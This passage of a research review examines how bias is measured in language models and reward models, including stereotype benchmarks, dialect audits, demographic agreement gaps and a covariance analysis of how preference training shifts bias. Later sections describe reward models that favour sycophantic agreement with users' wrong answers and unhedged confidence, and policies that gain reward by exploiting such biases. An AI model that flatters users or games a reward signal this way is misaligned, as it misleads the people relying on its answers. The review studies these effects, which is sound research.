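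*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced the WinoGender sentences, which each mention a worker, another person and a pronoun, to test whether software links the pronoun to the right person. In the version for reward models, the start of a sentence becomes the prompt, such as "The technician told the customer that", and the replies continue with "he", "she" or "they could pay with cash". Each comparison of two pronouns has 240 pairs of replies. Neither reply in a pair is correct, so this version measures which pronoun scores higher rather than whom the software links it to. In half of the pairs the pronoun refers to the other person, such as the customer, so only the other 120 pairs can directly link gender to an occupation.

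The summary statistic for both tests is the directional log-odds. If p is the share of pairs in which the first kind of text scores higher, it equals

log( p / (1 − p) ).

A reward model gets 0.41 if it scores the anti-stereotype higher in 60 per cent of pairs, zero if it does so in 50 per cent, and −0.41 if it does so in 40 per cent. Like a win rate, this measure depends only on which text in each pair scores higher, so a model that slightly favours the same side in every pair gets the same extreme value as one that strongly favours it.

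### Tests on generated answers

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, is a widely used test of bias in a model's answers. The model reads a short text about two people from different groups, then answers a question about which of them fits a description, such as being bad at maths. One version of the text lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version includes it, to test whether the model follows the evidence or the stereotype. Lum and colleagues object that hardly any user would ask a model to guess such a thing from so little information.

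Researchers also tested for bias in longer texts. They had Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. They covered 40 occupations, sampled each text 30 or 64 times, and counted pronouns to decide whether each one was about a man or a woman.

A more recent test measures bias in models' decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight models applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of the 192 basic profiles appeared with different Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common, but with the same qualifications. Bias here means the difference in score between two versions of one profile.

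For five of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations, a limit fixed in advance. The data for two others were too imprecise to tell whether the effect was below that limit. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite surnames a small advantage of 0.095 standard deviations. Showing that an effect is below a fixed limit is stronger evidence that it is negligible than a nonsignificant result, which can also come from too little data. Researchers who claim that preference training left bias unchanged could use the same kind of test, setting in advance the largest change they would ignore.

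The measured bias also depends on which profiles are compared. Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles with elite and common surnames almost the same scores, but it scored both about 3 points lower than the same profiles without a name.

### What counts as less bias?

| Measure | Result without bias | What that result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-guise probing | A score of 0 for every trait | If averaged over traits, large scores in opposite directions |
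| StereoSet pairs | Log-odds of 0 | Opposite biases about different groups |
| WinoGender pairs | Log-odds of 0 | "He" for some jobs and "she" for others |
| BBQ | "Can't tell" without evidence, the right answer with it | Bias in longer or more natural answers |
| Paired decisions | The same score for the same profile | A penalty that affects both versions |

StereoSet's original score is the percentage of items on which a model prefers the stereotype, ideally 50. As Nadeem and colleagues note, a model can reach 50 by preferring equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. In practice, one reward model in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests had an overall log-odds of −0.04, which combined a preference for gender stereotypes (−0.56) with a preference against racial ones (0.29).

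Biases in opposite directions cancel out in a signed average but not in an average distance from zero. Lum and colleagues calculated both for their stories. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of stories about women from the share about men. The signed version, which they call skew, is the average of these differences, and the other version is the average of their absolute values. They also computed a stereotype score, the share of stories that match the usual gender for the job minus the share that do not. An invented example with two occupations shows how far these measures can diverge.

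| | Nurses who are men | Engineers who are men | Signed average | Distance from zero | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Model A is unbiased and model B favours men according to the signed average, but model A is as biased as possible according to the other two measures. The right measure depends on the harm. The distance or the stereotype score suits someone who worries that children will see only female nurses, and the signed average suits someone who worries that men get most of the leading roles.

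Random variation pushes measured distances up. A perfectly balanced model would get a distance of about 0.14 by chance if it wrote 30 stories per occupation, and about 0.10 if it wrote 64. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs the same number of samples from each, and a fall in distance after training is weak evidence of reduced bias if the second test used more samples.

### Wording, labels and noise

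Small changes to a prompt can alter the result. Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, which changed between 9 and 32 per cent of the five reward models' WinoGender choices. A similar instruction changed 13 to 23 per cent of choices between stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, and moved one model's overall log-odds from 0.37 to −0.22. Even running identical inputs in batches of a different size, which should affect only numerical rounding, changed 2 to 20 per cent of WinoGender choices, so some of the pronoun preferences were evidently too small to mean anything.

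Hofmann and colleagues averaged their scores over several prompts to reduce the effect of any one wording. But averaging can't remove an effect that all the prompts share, such as the effect of the unusual demand to describe a stranger from one tweet.

Barnhart and colleagues point out that overt scores are also much noisier than covert ones, because there are thousands of tweets in AAE but only a few words that name a racial group. They tried to get around this by showing photographs of Black and white people, instead of labels, to Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a model that accepts images. The model associated the very favourable and very unfavourable traits with white people, whereas in the text-only test they had been associated with AAE. The reversal suggests that covert and overt bias can differ in direction, but some of it may come from the switch from text to pictures.

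The number of pairs limits precision too. StereoSet has 976 pairs about race in this format but 78 about religion. When a model's choices are split about evenly, the 95 per cent interval for the log-odds is about ±0.13 for race and ±0.44 for religion, so the test could detect only a large change in religious bias.

The texts in a pair can also differ in ways unrelated to the group. In StereoSet, 41 per cent of the stereotypes have a negative tone compared with 33 per cent of the anti-stereotypes, so a reward model that gives cheerful text higher scores will tend to give stereotypes lower scores as a side effect. In WinoGender, replacing "she" with "they" changes "was" to "were" in 34 of the 240 pairs, and three of the five reward models gave "they" the higher score more often in those pairs. *WinoPron* (2024) makes a related criticism of the original WinoGender analysis, which treated forms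 such as "he" and "him" as equivalent and covered only masculine and feminine pronouns.

### Do associations predict behaviour?

Most of the early evidence concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. A standard test of their bias checks, for example, whether words for men lie closer to words about careers than words for women do. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues raised and lowered this bias in English and Spanish embeddings, then used the embeddings in systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation between embedding bias and bias in the resulting systems that held across all tasks and languages. The clearest exception was a moderate correlation for English pronoun resolution with one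 type of embedding.

Later studies found that the correlation between the two tests depends heavily on how closely they match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the experiment with the same words in the embedding test and the application test. It found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour when both tests used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

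Lum and colleagues compared bias tests based on word probabilities with tests in which language models wrote stories, user descriptions and exercises. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the least biased of three sizes on all three word-probability tests, but in only two of nine comparisons on the writing tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. The writing tasks also disagreed with one another, so the inconsistency is not limited to tests based on word probabilities. Bias measured in bedtime stories may be a poor guide to bias in language exercises, even with the same model and occupations. The study covers only seven older models and one type of bias, but its results are a clear reason not to choose a model by a single test.

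Abdullah X found a similar gap between what models state and what they decide. When asked to divide 100 points among levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet the surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of this association and the surnames' effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. A strong correlation was also unlikely because the effects on decisions hardly varied. The individual cases are more convincing because they show that a model can have a strong association and not act on it when it has good evidence about a candidate.

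The trials in Hofmann and colleagues' study offered no such evidence, so dialect had the greatest opportunity to affect the results. None of the comparisons between associations and behaviour used matched-guise scores, so it remains uncertain how well those scores predict how a model treats AAE speakers in ordinary conversations. If training lowers a model's covert bias score, a researcher can say that the model links certain words less strongly to a dialect, but must compare its answers to show that AAE speakers now get better ones. Passing one test is also weak evidence that bias is absent. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* cautions that WinoGender can demonstrate gender bias in a system but cannot rule it out.

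## Do reward models prefer biased answers?

Many reward models do, but the direction of the preference depends on the kind of bias and on the model. In the largest audit of stereotypes, most of the dedicated reward models scored gender and occupational stereotypes higher than their opposites, while the highest-ranked ones tended to score racial stereotypes lower than their opposites. Other audits have found reward models that penalize text in African American English, hedged answers, and correct answers that contradict the user.

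To test a reward model for bias, researchers give it two answers to the same prompt, differing in one feature such as a pronoun or dialect, and compare the scores. If the answers are otherwise the same, that feature explains any difference in score. Swapping "he" for "she" in sentences about workers changed Eurus-RM-7B's scores by about 27 points on average and ArmoRM's by 0.002, largely because the two models use very different scales. Researchers therefore compare reward models by how often one text outscores the other, or by Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation.

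### Stereotypes about gender, work, race and religion

Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored the StereoSet and WinoGender pairs with 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and 11 were language models trained with DPO or a similar method, whose implicit reward served as the score. They studied five of the dedicated models closely. All five do well on RewardBench, the standard accuracy benchmark, so their biases are unlikely to come from general incompetence. The table gives their log-odds on StereoSet, where a negative number means the stereotype scored higher more often than the anti-stereotype.

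| Reward model | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −0.56 | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| ArmoRM | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| INF-ORM-70B | −0.52 | −0.44 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| InternLM2-7B | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −0.58 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.21 |

Skywork-8B's total is near zero because it scored the gender stereotype higher in 64 per cent of pairs but the racial stereotype in only 43 per cent. For religion, only InternLM2-7B's interval excludes zero.

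The wider group of 16 dedicated reward models shows the same pattern for gender and occupation. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, twelve significantly favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured anti-stereotypes.

The reward models did not all lean the same way on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun. Skywork-8B scored "he" above "she" in 73 per cent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored "she" higher in 65 per cent. ArmoRM had no overall lean, even though it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Six of the 16 dedicated models were indistinguishable from neutral on WinoGender, but three of those six still favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

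Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favour irrelevant sentences. When the alternative was an unrelated sentence, four of the five models scored the stereotype higher in 87 to 95 per cent of pairs, as a reward model that follows the context should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56 per cent. OffsetBias, trained on data meant to remove evaluation biases, did so in 69 per cent. Across the 16 models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to score irrelevant sentences higher, with a correlation of 0.63.

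The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. When an instruction to continue the text was added, InternLM2-7B scored the coherent stereotype above the unrelated sentence in about 87 per cent of pairs, and its overall avoidance of stereotypes disappeared. The gender, occupational and racial preferences of the five models mostly kept their direction under the new prompt, so those findings are more robust than any single model's total score.

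### Does a better benchmark score mean less bias?

RewardBench scores exist for 24 of the 27 models, 13 of them dedicated reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez correlated these scores with their own measures, including tests of safety, everyday moral norms and ethical judgement, all three of which have right answers.

| Correlation of RewardBench score with | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
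|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoidance of racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoidance of gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 | −0.27 |

With 24 models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. The figure of −0.37 for gender mostly reflects the difference between the two types of model, and does not mean that better reward models are more sexist. The DPO-trained models are close to neutral on gender and rank lower on RewardBench, while the dedicated ones favour the stereotype at every rank.

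Even the correlations for race and religion are little help in choosing between two similar reward models. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each model with the average of its family (the models built on the same pretrained language model), the correlations fell to about zero (−0.06 for race and −0.01 for religion). A model's family is therefore a better guide to its bias than its rank within the family, and a developer who picks the higher-ranked of two Llama 3 reward models has no reason to expect less racial stereotyping. Without the four Llama 3 models, the original correlations dropped to 0.34 and 0.39, and neither was statistically significant.

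A high safety score can hide the same weakness. In the safety test, discrimination was the hardest of five risk categories for four of the five models. ArmoRM ranked the safe answer first in 76 per cent of the discrimination cases, but in 91 per cent of the cases about leaking private or dangerous information.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Families could differ because a reward model starts as a copy of a language model and keeps some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 wordings and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then looked up the scores of words from a list that psychologists use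 to distinguish agency (success, ability, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship).

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4. Both families scored communion words highly, but the ten top-scoring tokens included an average of 2.3 agency words for the Llama models and none for the Gemma models. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

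The causal evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same preference pairs and settings for both starting models. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. About 100,000 pairs from a second dataset were enough to remove most of the gap. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the other two after that much training.

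These experiments make it plausible that the differences between families arise because reward models inherit gender stereotypes in the same way. They don't prove this, because they cover only one-word answers and two broad values.

### Hostile statements and DPO's implicit reward

A DPO-trained model can look neutral on gender because the test leaves out some groups. StereoSet's gender items mostly concern women and men. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) studied bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people in 16 models. These were Pythia and Llama models in four sizes, each in four versions: pretrained, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO alone, and after both.

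The test of implicit reward used 15,600 pairs of hostile sentences, such as claims that a group is unfit for professional work. One sentence in each pair named a gender-diverse group, and the other named a group such as men or women. The table shows how often the sentence about the gender-diverse group had the higher implicit reward. Without bias, the figure would be 50 per cent.

| Model | DPO alone | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
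|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 58% | 51% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 72% | 61% |
| Llama 7B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 13B | 74% | 92% |

The implicit reward compares the trained model with its reference model, so these figures measure what DPO changed and leave out the bias the reference model already had. In the Llama models, DPO's choices correlated only weakly with the reference model's leaning, at 0.21 or less. In the Pythia models, the correlation was near zero or negative.

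The hostile sentences alone can't show that DPO taught hostility, because DPO might have made any sentence that names a less common group more likely, including a flattering one. Ovalle and colleagues also tested generated text, which avoids this problem. They gave the models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and had a classifier identify continuations that portrayed the person negatively. For the pretrained Llama 13B, the share of negative continuations was 3.9 percentage points higher for gender-diverse people than for men and women. DPO alone widened this gap to 9.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning widened it to 12.3 points, and adding DPO after that brought it to 13.1. For Pythia 6.9B, DPO alone narrowed the gap from 11.3 points to 8.0.

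### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) audited 17 reward models for bias against African American English, which they call African American Language. They took the prompts and answers in RewardBench, removed those about programming, and translated the rest into the dialect with two sets of rules, one that changed the grammar and one that changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

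All 17 reward models ranked the better answer first less often after translation into African American English. The loss averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied the PIN when the question was in Standard American English, but reversed that ranking when the question and answers were in African American English.

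A second test compared the two versions of the same answer directly. Every reward model gave the standard version higher scores, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. Mire and colleagues also tested human-written text, using tweets and transcribed speech in African American English with human translations into standard English. But only six reward models favoured the standard version of these texts, while nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference.

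The rule-based translations may therefore exaggerate the bias, because a reward model could be penalising clumsy text. But the human-written texts are an imperfect check, since they had no prompt and were not much like an assistant's answers. The loss of accuracy is the most convincing result, although it also depends on the translations.

OffsetBias, one of the two scorers in Barnhart and colleagues' study of covert bias, was among the 17. It favoured the standard version in both kinds of text and lost 5 points of accuracy on the translated benchmark. This would matter little for the study's reward check if the trained models all answered in standard English, but a great deal if a researcher used OffsetBias to score a model that had learned to reply in the user's dialect.

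### Whose preferences does the score match?

A reward model can also fit some groups' preferences better than others'. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers and described their own backgrounds. For each of nine reward models, they calculated how often the model ranked a pair of answers the same way the user had. They then calculated the gap in agreement between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

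| Groups by | Gap in agreement across nine reward models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The gap compares only the two most extreme groups, so it tends to be larger when there are many groups or when some are small. One reward model had a 10-point gap between religions that was compatible with chance (p = 0.22). The differences by ethnicity are better established, since they were significant for all nine models.

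For *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Elle had seven reward models score possible answers to 493 US survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the responses of 60 demographic groups. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. The order of the groups from best to worst matched was much more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models tended to match people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

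That shared order may not reflect shared opinions. The conversion to percentages uses raw scores, so a reward model whose scores are close together gives every answer a similar percentage. Groups whose members are evenly divided would then match best, whatever they believe. Elle also added a description of the target group to the prompt, but this had little effect and usually did not improve the match.

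Reward models can be trained to treat groups more equally, but this can make them less accurate. Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions from the viewpoint of different groups, then fine-tuned two reward models to give those answers similar scores. For the one based on Llama 3.2 3B, the average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its average RewardBench score fell from 91 to 82. A reward model that ranked answers at random would have no gap, so the lower accuracy could explain some of the reduction. However, agreement also rose for some groups with which the original model had agreed poorly, which random errors would not explain.

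### Length, hedging, answer order, sycophancy and style

Tests of stylistic bias can use questions with known answers, which makes it easier to separate style from quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on a small model called DeBERTa.

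The test for length bias used three answers to each school maths problem: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one of nearly 480 words. An unbiased reward model would rank the short and long correct answers above the wrong one equally often. The DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, so efforts to remove the earlier bias towards long answers seem to have created a bias against them.

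Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. The models also gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged, which rewards unjustified confidence. In multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option to a different position changed the results by 2 to 28 per cent.

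To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer could not explain a preference for a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
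| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

The AllenAI model nearly always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with most users who were wrong. Its accuracy on questions where the user suggested no answer would not have shown this.

The last test checked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 chatbot answers, the researchers measured how likely each answer was under one language model relative to a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some language models it was 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. A policy could therefore gain a little reward by sounding like a favoured model. The test did not control for quality, so some of the correlation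 may arise because certain models write better answers.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple correction that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, h, just before it calculates the score. They averaged h over examples with the unwanted feature, subtracted the average over examples without it, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents the feature. The correction removes that direction from every new text before scoring:

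corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

It reduced the biases for length and hedging in all five models and the effect of answer order in three. With all three corrections in place, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, the length correction nearly removed the link between length and score, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

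The method failed for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, or caused other losses. The researchers expect the method to work poorly for style too, because a model's style is closely tied to the content of its answers. They did not try to remove social stereotypes.

### Bias, quality or legitimate taste?

A difference in scores is not always a fault, because reward models are supposed to favour better answers and people may reasonably like brevity or a formal tone. What an audit holds fixed determines whether it can distinguish bias from these legitimate preferences.

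Tests with known answers handle this problem best, because a user's preference for short answers doesn't justify ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. WinoGender also leaves little room for differences in quality, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun and sometimes the verb.

StereoSet is weaker on this point, because its paired sentences can also differ in tone or plausibility. Scoring the same two sentences after a context about another group would help. Write S for the stereotype, T for the anti-stereotype, and g and h for the two contexts. The quantity of interest is

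[ r(g, S) − r(g, T) ] − [ r(h, S) − r(h, T) ].

Suppose the first bracket is 0.8 and the second is 0.7. The reward model then scores sentence S above T by nearly the same amount for both groups, and only the 0.1 difference between the brackets depends on which group the sentence describes. The same design would fix the test of hostile sentences about gender-diverse people, with flattering sentences in place of T.

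Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours replies in standard English may therefore match what many users want. The loss of accuracy on text in the dialect is harder to defend this way, since nobody benefits when a reward model picks the worse answer more often.

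Gaps in agreement between groups are the hardest to judge, because the groups may want different things. In PRISM, Black and African participants gave more weight than others to creativity, diversity and personalisation. Suppose 70 per cent of one group prefers answer A and 60 per cent of another prefers answer B. A reward model that scores A higher agrees with 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. If it scores B higher, it agrees with 30 per cent and 60 per cent. Either way, it agrees with one group more than the other. A fairer standard would compare the reward model's agreement with each group to the highest rate that any single ranking could achieve for that group. This would also allow for groups whose members disagree more among themselves.

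In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, Llama and Gemma reward models learned from identical human choices, so the gap between them cannot have come from the raters. Researchers could use the same method to check whether gender stereotypes in reward models merely reflect the raters, by training reward models from several pretrained models on one set of preferences and comparing their StereoSet scores. Any consistent difference would come from the starting model. A stereotype that all of them shared could still come from the preferences, from pretraining text they had in common, or from the test sentences.

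## Why does training for reward raise or lower bias?

Preference training shifts a model towards answers that score higher, so biased answers become more common if they tend to outscore unbiased answers to the same prompt, and rarer if they score lower. Audits of reward models show whether biased texts score higher or lower among texts that researchers chose. Predicting the effect of training also requires knowing how reward varies with bias among the answers given by the model being trained.

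### Covariance sets the direction

Let b(x, y) be the bias of answer y to prompt x. It can be 1 for a biased answer and 0 for any other, or a score on a finer scale. Write s for 1/β, the strength of optimisation. It is zero for the reference model and grows as the KL penalty loosens. The optimal policy, the reference model reweighted by reward, is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( s × r(x, y) ) / Z(x).

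Take the logarithm of both sides and increase s slightly. The term for the reference model stays the same, the reward term grows at the rate r(x, y), and log Z(x) grows at a rate equal to the policy's average reward on this prompt. So

rate of change of log π(y|x) = r(x, y) − average reward.

An answer gains probability while it scores above the policy's current average and loses probability once the average overtakes it. To find the effect on bias, multiply this rate by π(y|x) and b(x, y) and add up over all answers:

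rate of change of average bias = average of (b × r) − (average of b) × (average of r).

The right-hand side is the covariance of bias and reward, Cov(b, r). It is positive when biased answers tend to have high scores and negative when they tend to have low ones. Putting reward in the place of bias gives the rate at which average reward changes, which is the variance of reward, Var(r). A variance is never negative, so stronger optimisation never lowers the average reward of the ideal policy. Dividing one rate by the other gives the change in bias for each point of reward gained:

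slope = Cov(b, r) / Var(r).

This is also the slope of the straight line that best fits bias against reward among the policy's answers to the prompt.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the covariance result for any bounded measure of behaviour. Their beta is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger beta in their paper means stronger optimisation.

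The covariance is calculated across answers to a single prompt, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward doesn't affect it. For a set of prompts, the change in bias is the average of the per-prompt covariances. Each covariance is calculated under the policy at its current strength of optimisation, not the reference model, so it can shrink, grow or change sign during training.

### A worked example

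Suppose 30 per cent of the reference model's answers to a prompt are biased and beta is 1. If biased answers score 1 and the others 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a biased answer by e^1, or 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.17, so 54 per cent of answers are now biased. If the scores are swapped, the optimal policy divides the odds by 2.72 and the biased share falls to 14 per cent.

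| Rewards | Biased share, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers 1, others 0 | 30% → 54% | 0.30 → 0.54 |
| Biased answers 0, others 1 | 30% → 14% | 0.70 → 0.86 |
| Half of each group 1, half 0 | 30% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.73 |

Average reward rises in every row, so the increase alone doesn't show which way bias moved. In the last row, reward depends on something unrelated to bias, such as how well the answer addresses the question, so training works as intended and leaves bias unchanged. The DPO model in the dialect study by Barnhart and colleagues, which gained reward without losing its covert bias, may be an example.

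Real rewards depend mostly on things other than bias, so the slope of bias on reward is small, but bias can still change a lot if training gains a lot of reward. Suppose biased answers still score 1 point more on average, but other qualities add independent, bell-shaped variation with a standard deviation of 2. At the start, the covariance is still 0.21, but the variance of the reward rises from 0.21 to 4.21, so the slope falls from 1 to 0.05. At a beta of 1, the biased share still climbs to 54 per cent, as before, because reward now rises by more than 4 points.

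### When bias is a gap between groups

Many social biases can be seen only by comparing the answers different groups get. A curt reply to someone who writes in African American English (AAE) is evidence of bias only if people who write in Standard American English (SAE) get better replies. For these biases, the rule applies to each group's prompts separately, and the gap between the groups changes at a rate equal to the difference between their covariances.

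Suppose the reference model gives condescending replies to 30 per cent of AAE messages and 10 per cent of SAE messages, and the reward model scores a respectful reply 1 point higher than a condescending one in either dialect. After training with a beta of 1, the shares fall to about 14 and 4 per cent. The gap between them halves, from 20 points to about 10, but the log of their ratio, which is how matched-guise probing measures bias, rises from 1.10 to 1.24. Both groups get better replies, yet the model is slightly more biased by that measure. A reward that is the same for both groups multiplies the odds of a bad answer by the same factor in each, so it can't remove a difference in odds that the reference model already had.

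### Where the rule needs care

A few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one group of answers has the higher average reward but the other contains the highest-scoring answers. For example, suppose every biased answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of the unbiased answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 4. The unbiased answers then average only 0.2, compared with 1 for the biased ones.

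| Beta | Biased share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 24% | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.91 |

Weak optimisation raises the bias because it follows the average scores, but strong optimisation nearly eliminates it by concentrating on the few answers that score 4. If the biased answers instead had the lower average but the highest individual scores, a bias that fell under weak optimisation could rise sharply under strong optimisation. An audit that compares only average scores would miss this, so it should also compare the highest-scoring answers in each group.

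Prompts on which the model's answers rarely or never vary are another exception. If an answer is either biased or not, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, where p is the biased share. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when p is 30 per cent but only 0.01 when p is 1 per cent. In the first row of the worked example, a starting share of 1 per cent would have risen to only 2.7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model is sure of a fact, whatever the user believes, training has little sycophantic agreement to amplify. For the same reason, training on prompts where every sampled answer is biased does little to teach the model a better one.

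Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but it depends on the ranking of the answers, not the size of the reward gaps. If biased answers always score higher, the best of four is biased unless all four are unbiased, so the share of biased answers rises from 30 to 76 per cent. If they always score lower, the best of four is biased only if all four are, and the share drops below 1 per cent. A reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10, whereas reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty would barely respond to the smaller gap.

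Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to trace a bias from the people who label the data to the finished policy, and notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how reward varies across answers. The formula also treats every prompt as a separate problem, but a language model uses one set of weights for all of them, so a habit learned on one kind of prompt can appear on others.

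### Sycophancy as a test of the rule

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's stated false belief. They first worked out when preference data would produce a reward that favours agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes labelers' choices, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing one.

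A reward model can score agreement lower than correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because the scores reflect the average log-odds of winning. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are so bad that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, with a weighted average of −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower. Average log-odds are also a less reliable guide to the reward when people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting reward favours correction.

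The experiment added pressure from the user to questions from factual tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others questioned the model's first reply. Each prompt received 128 answers, 64 generated under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

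Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, with no visible benefit from larger size, and it was slightly higher when the user questioned the first reply. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style may explain some of the gap. An instruction to support the user could also make answers warmer or less hedged, and they didn't control for length or tone.

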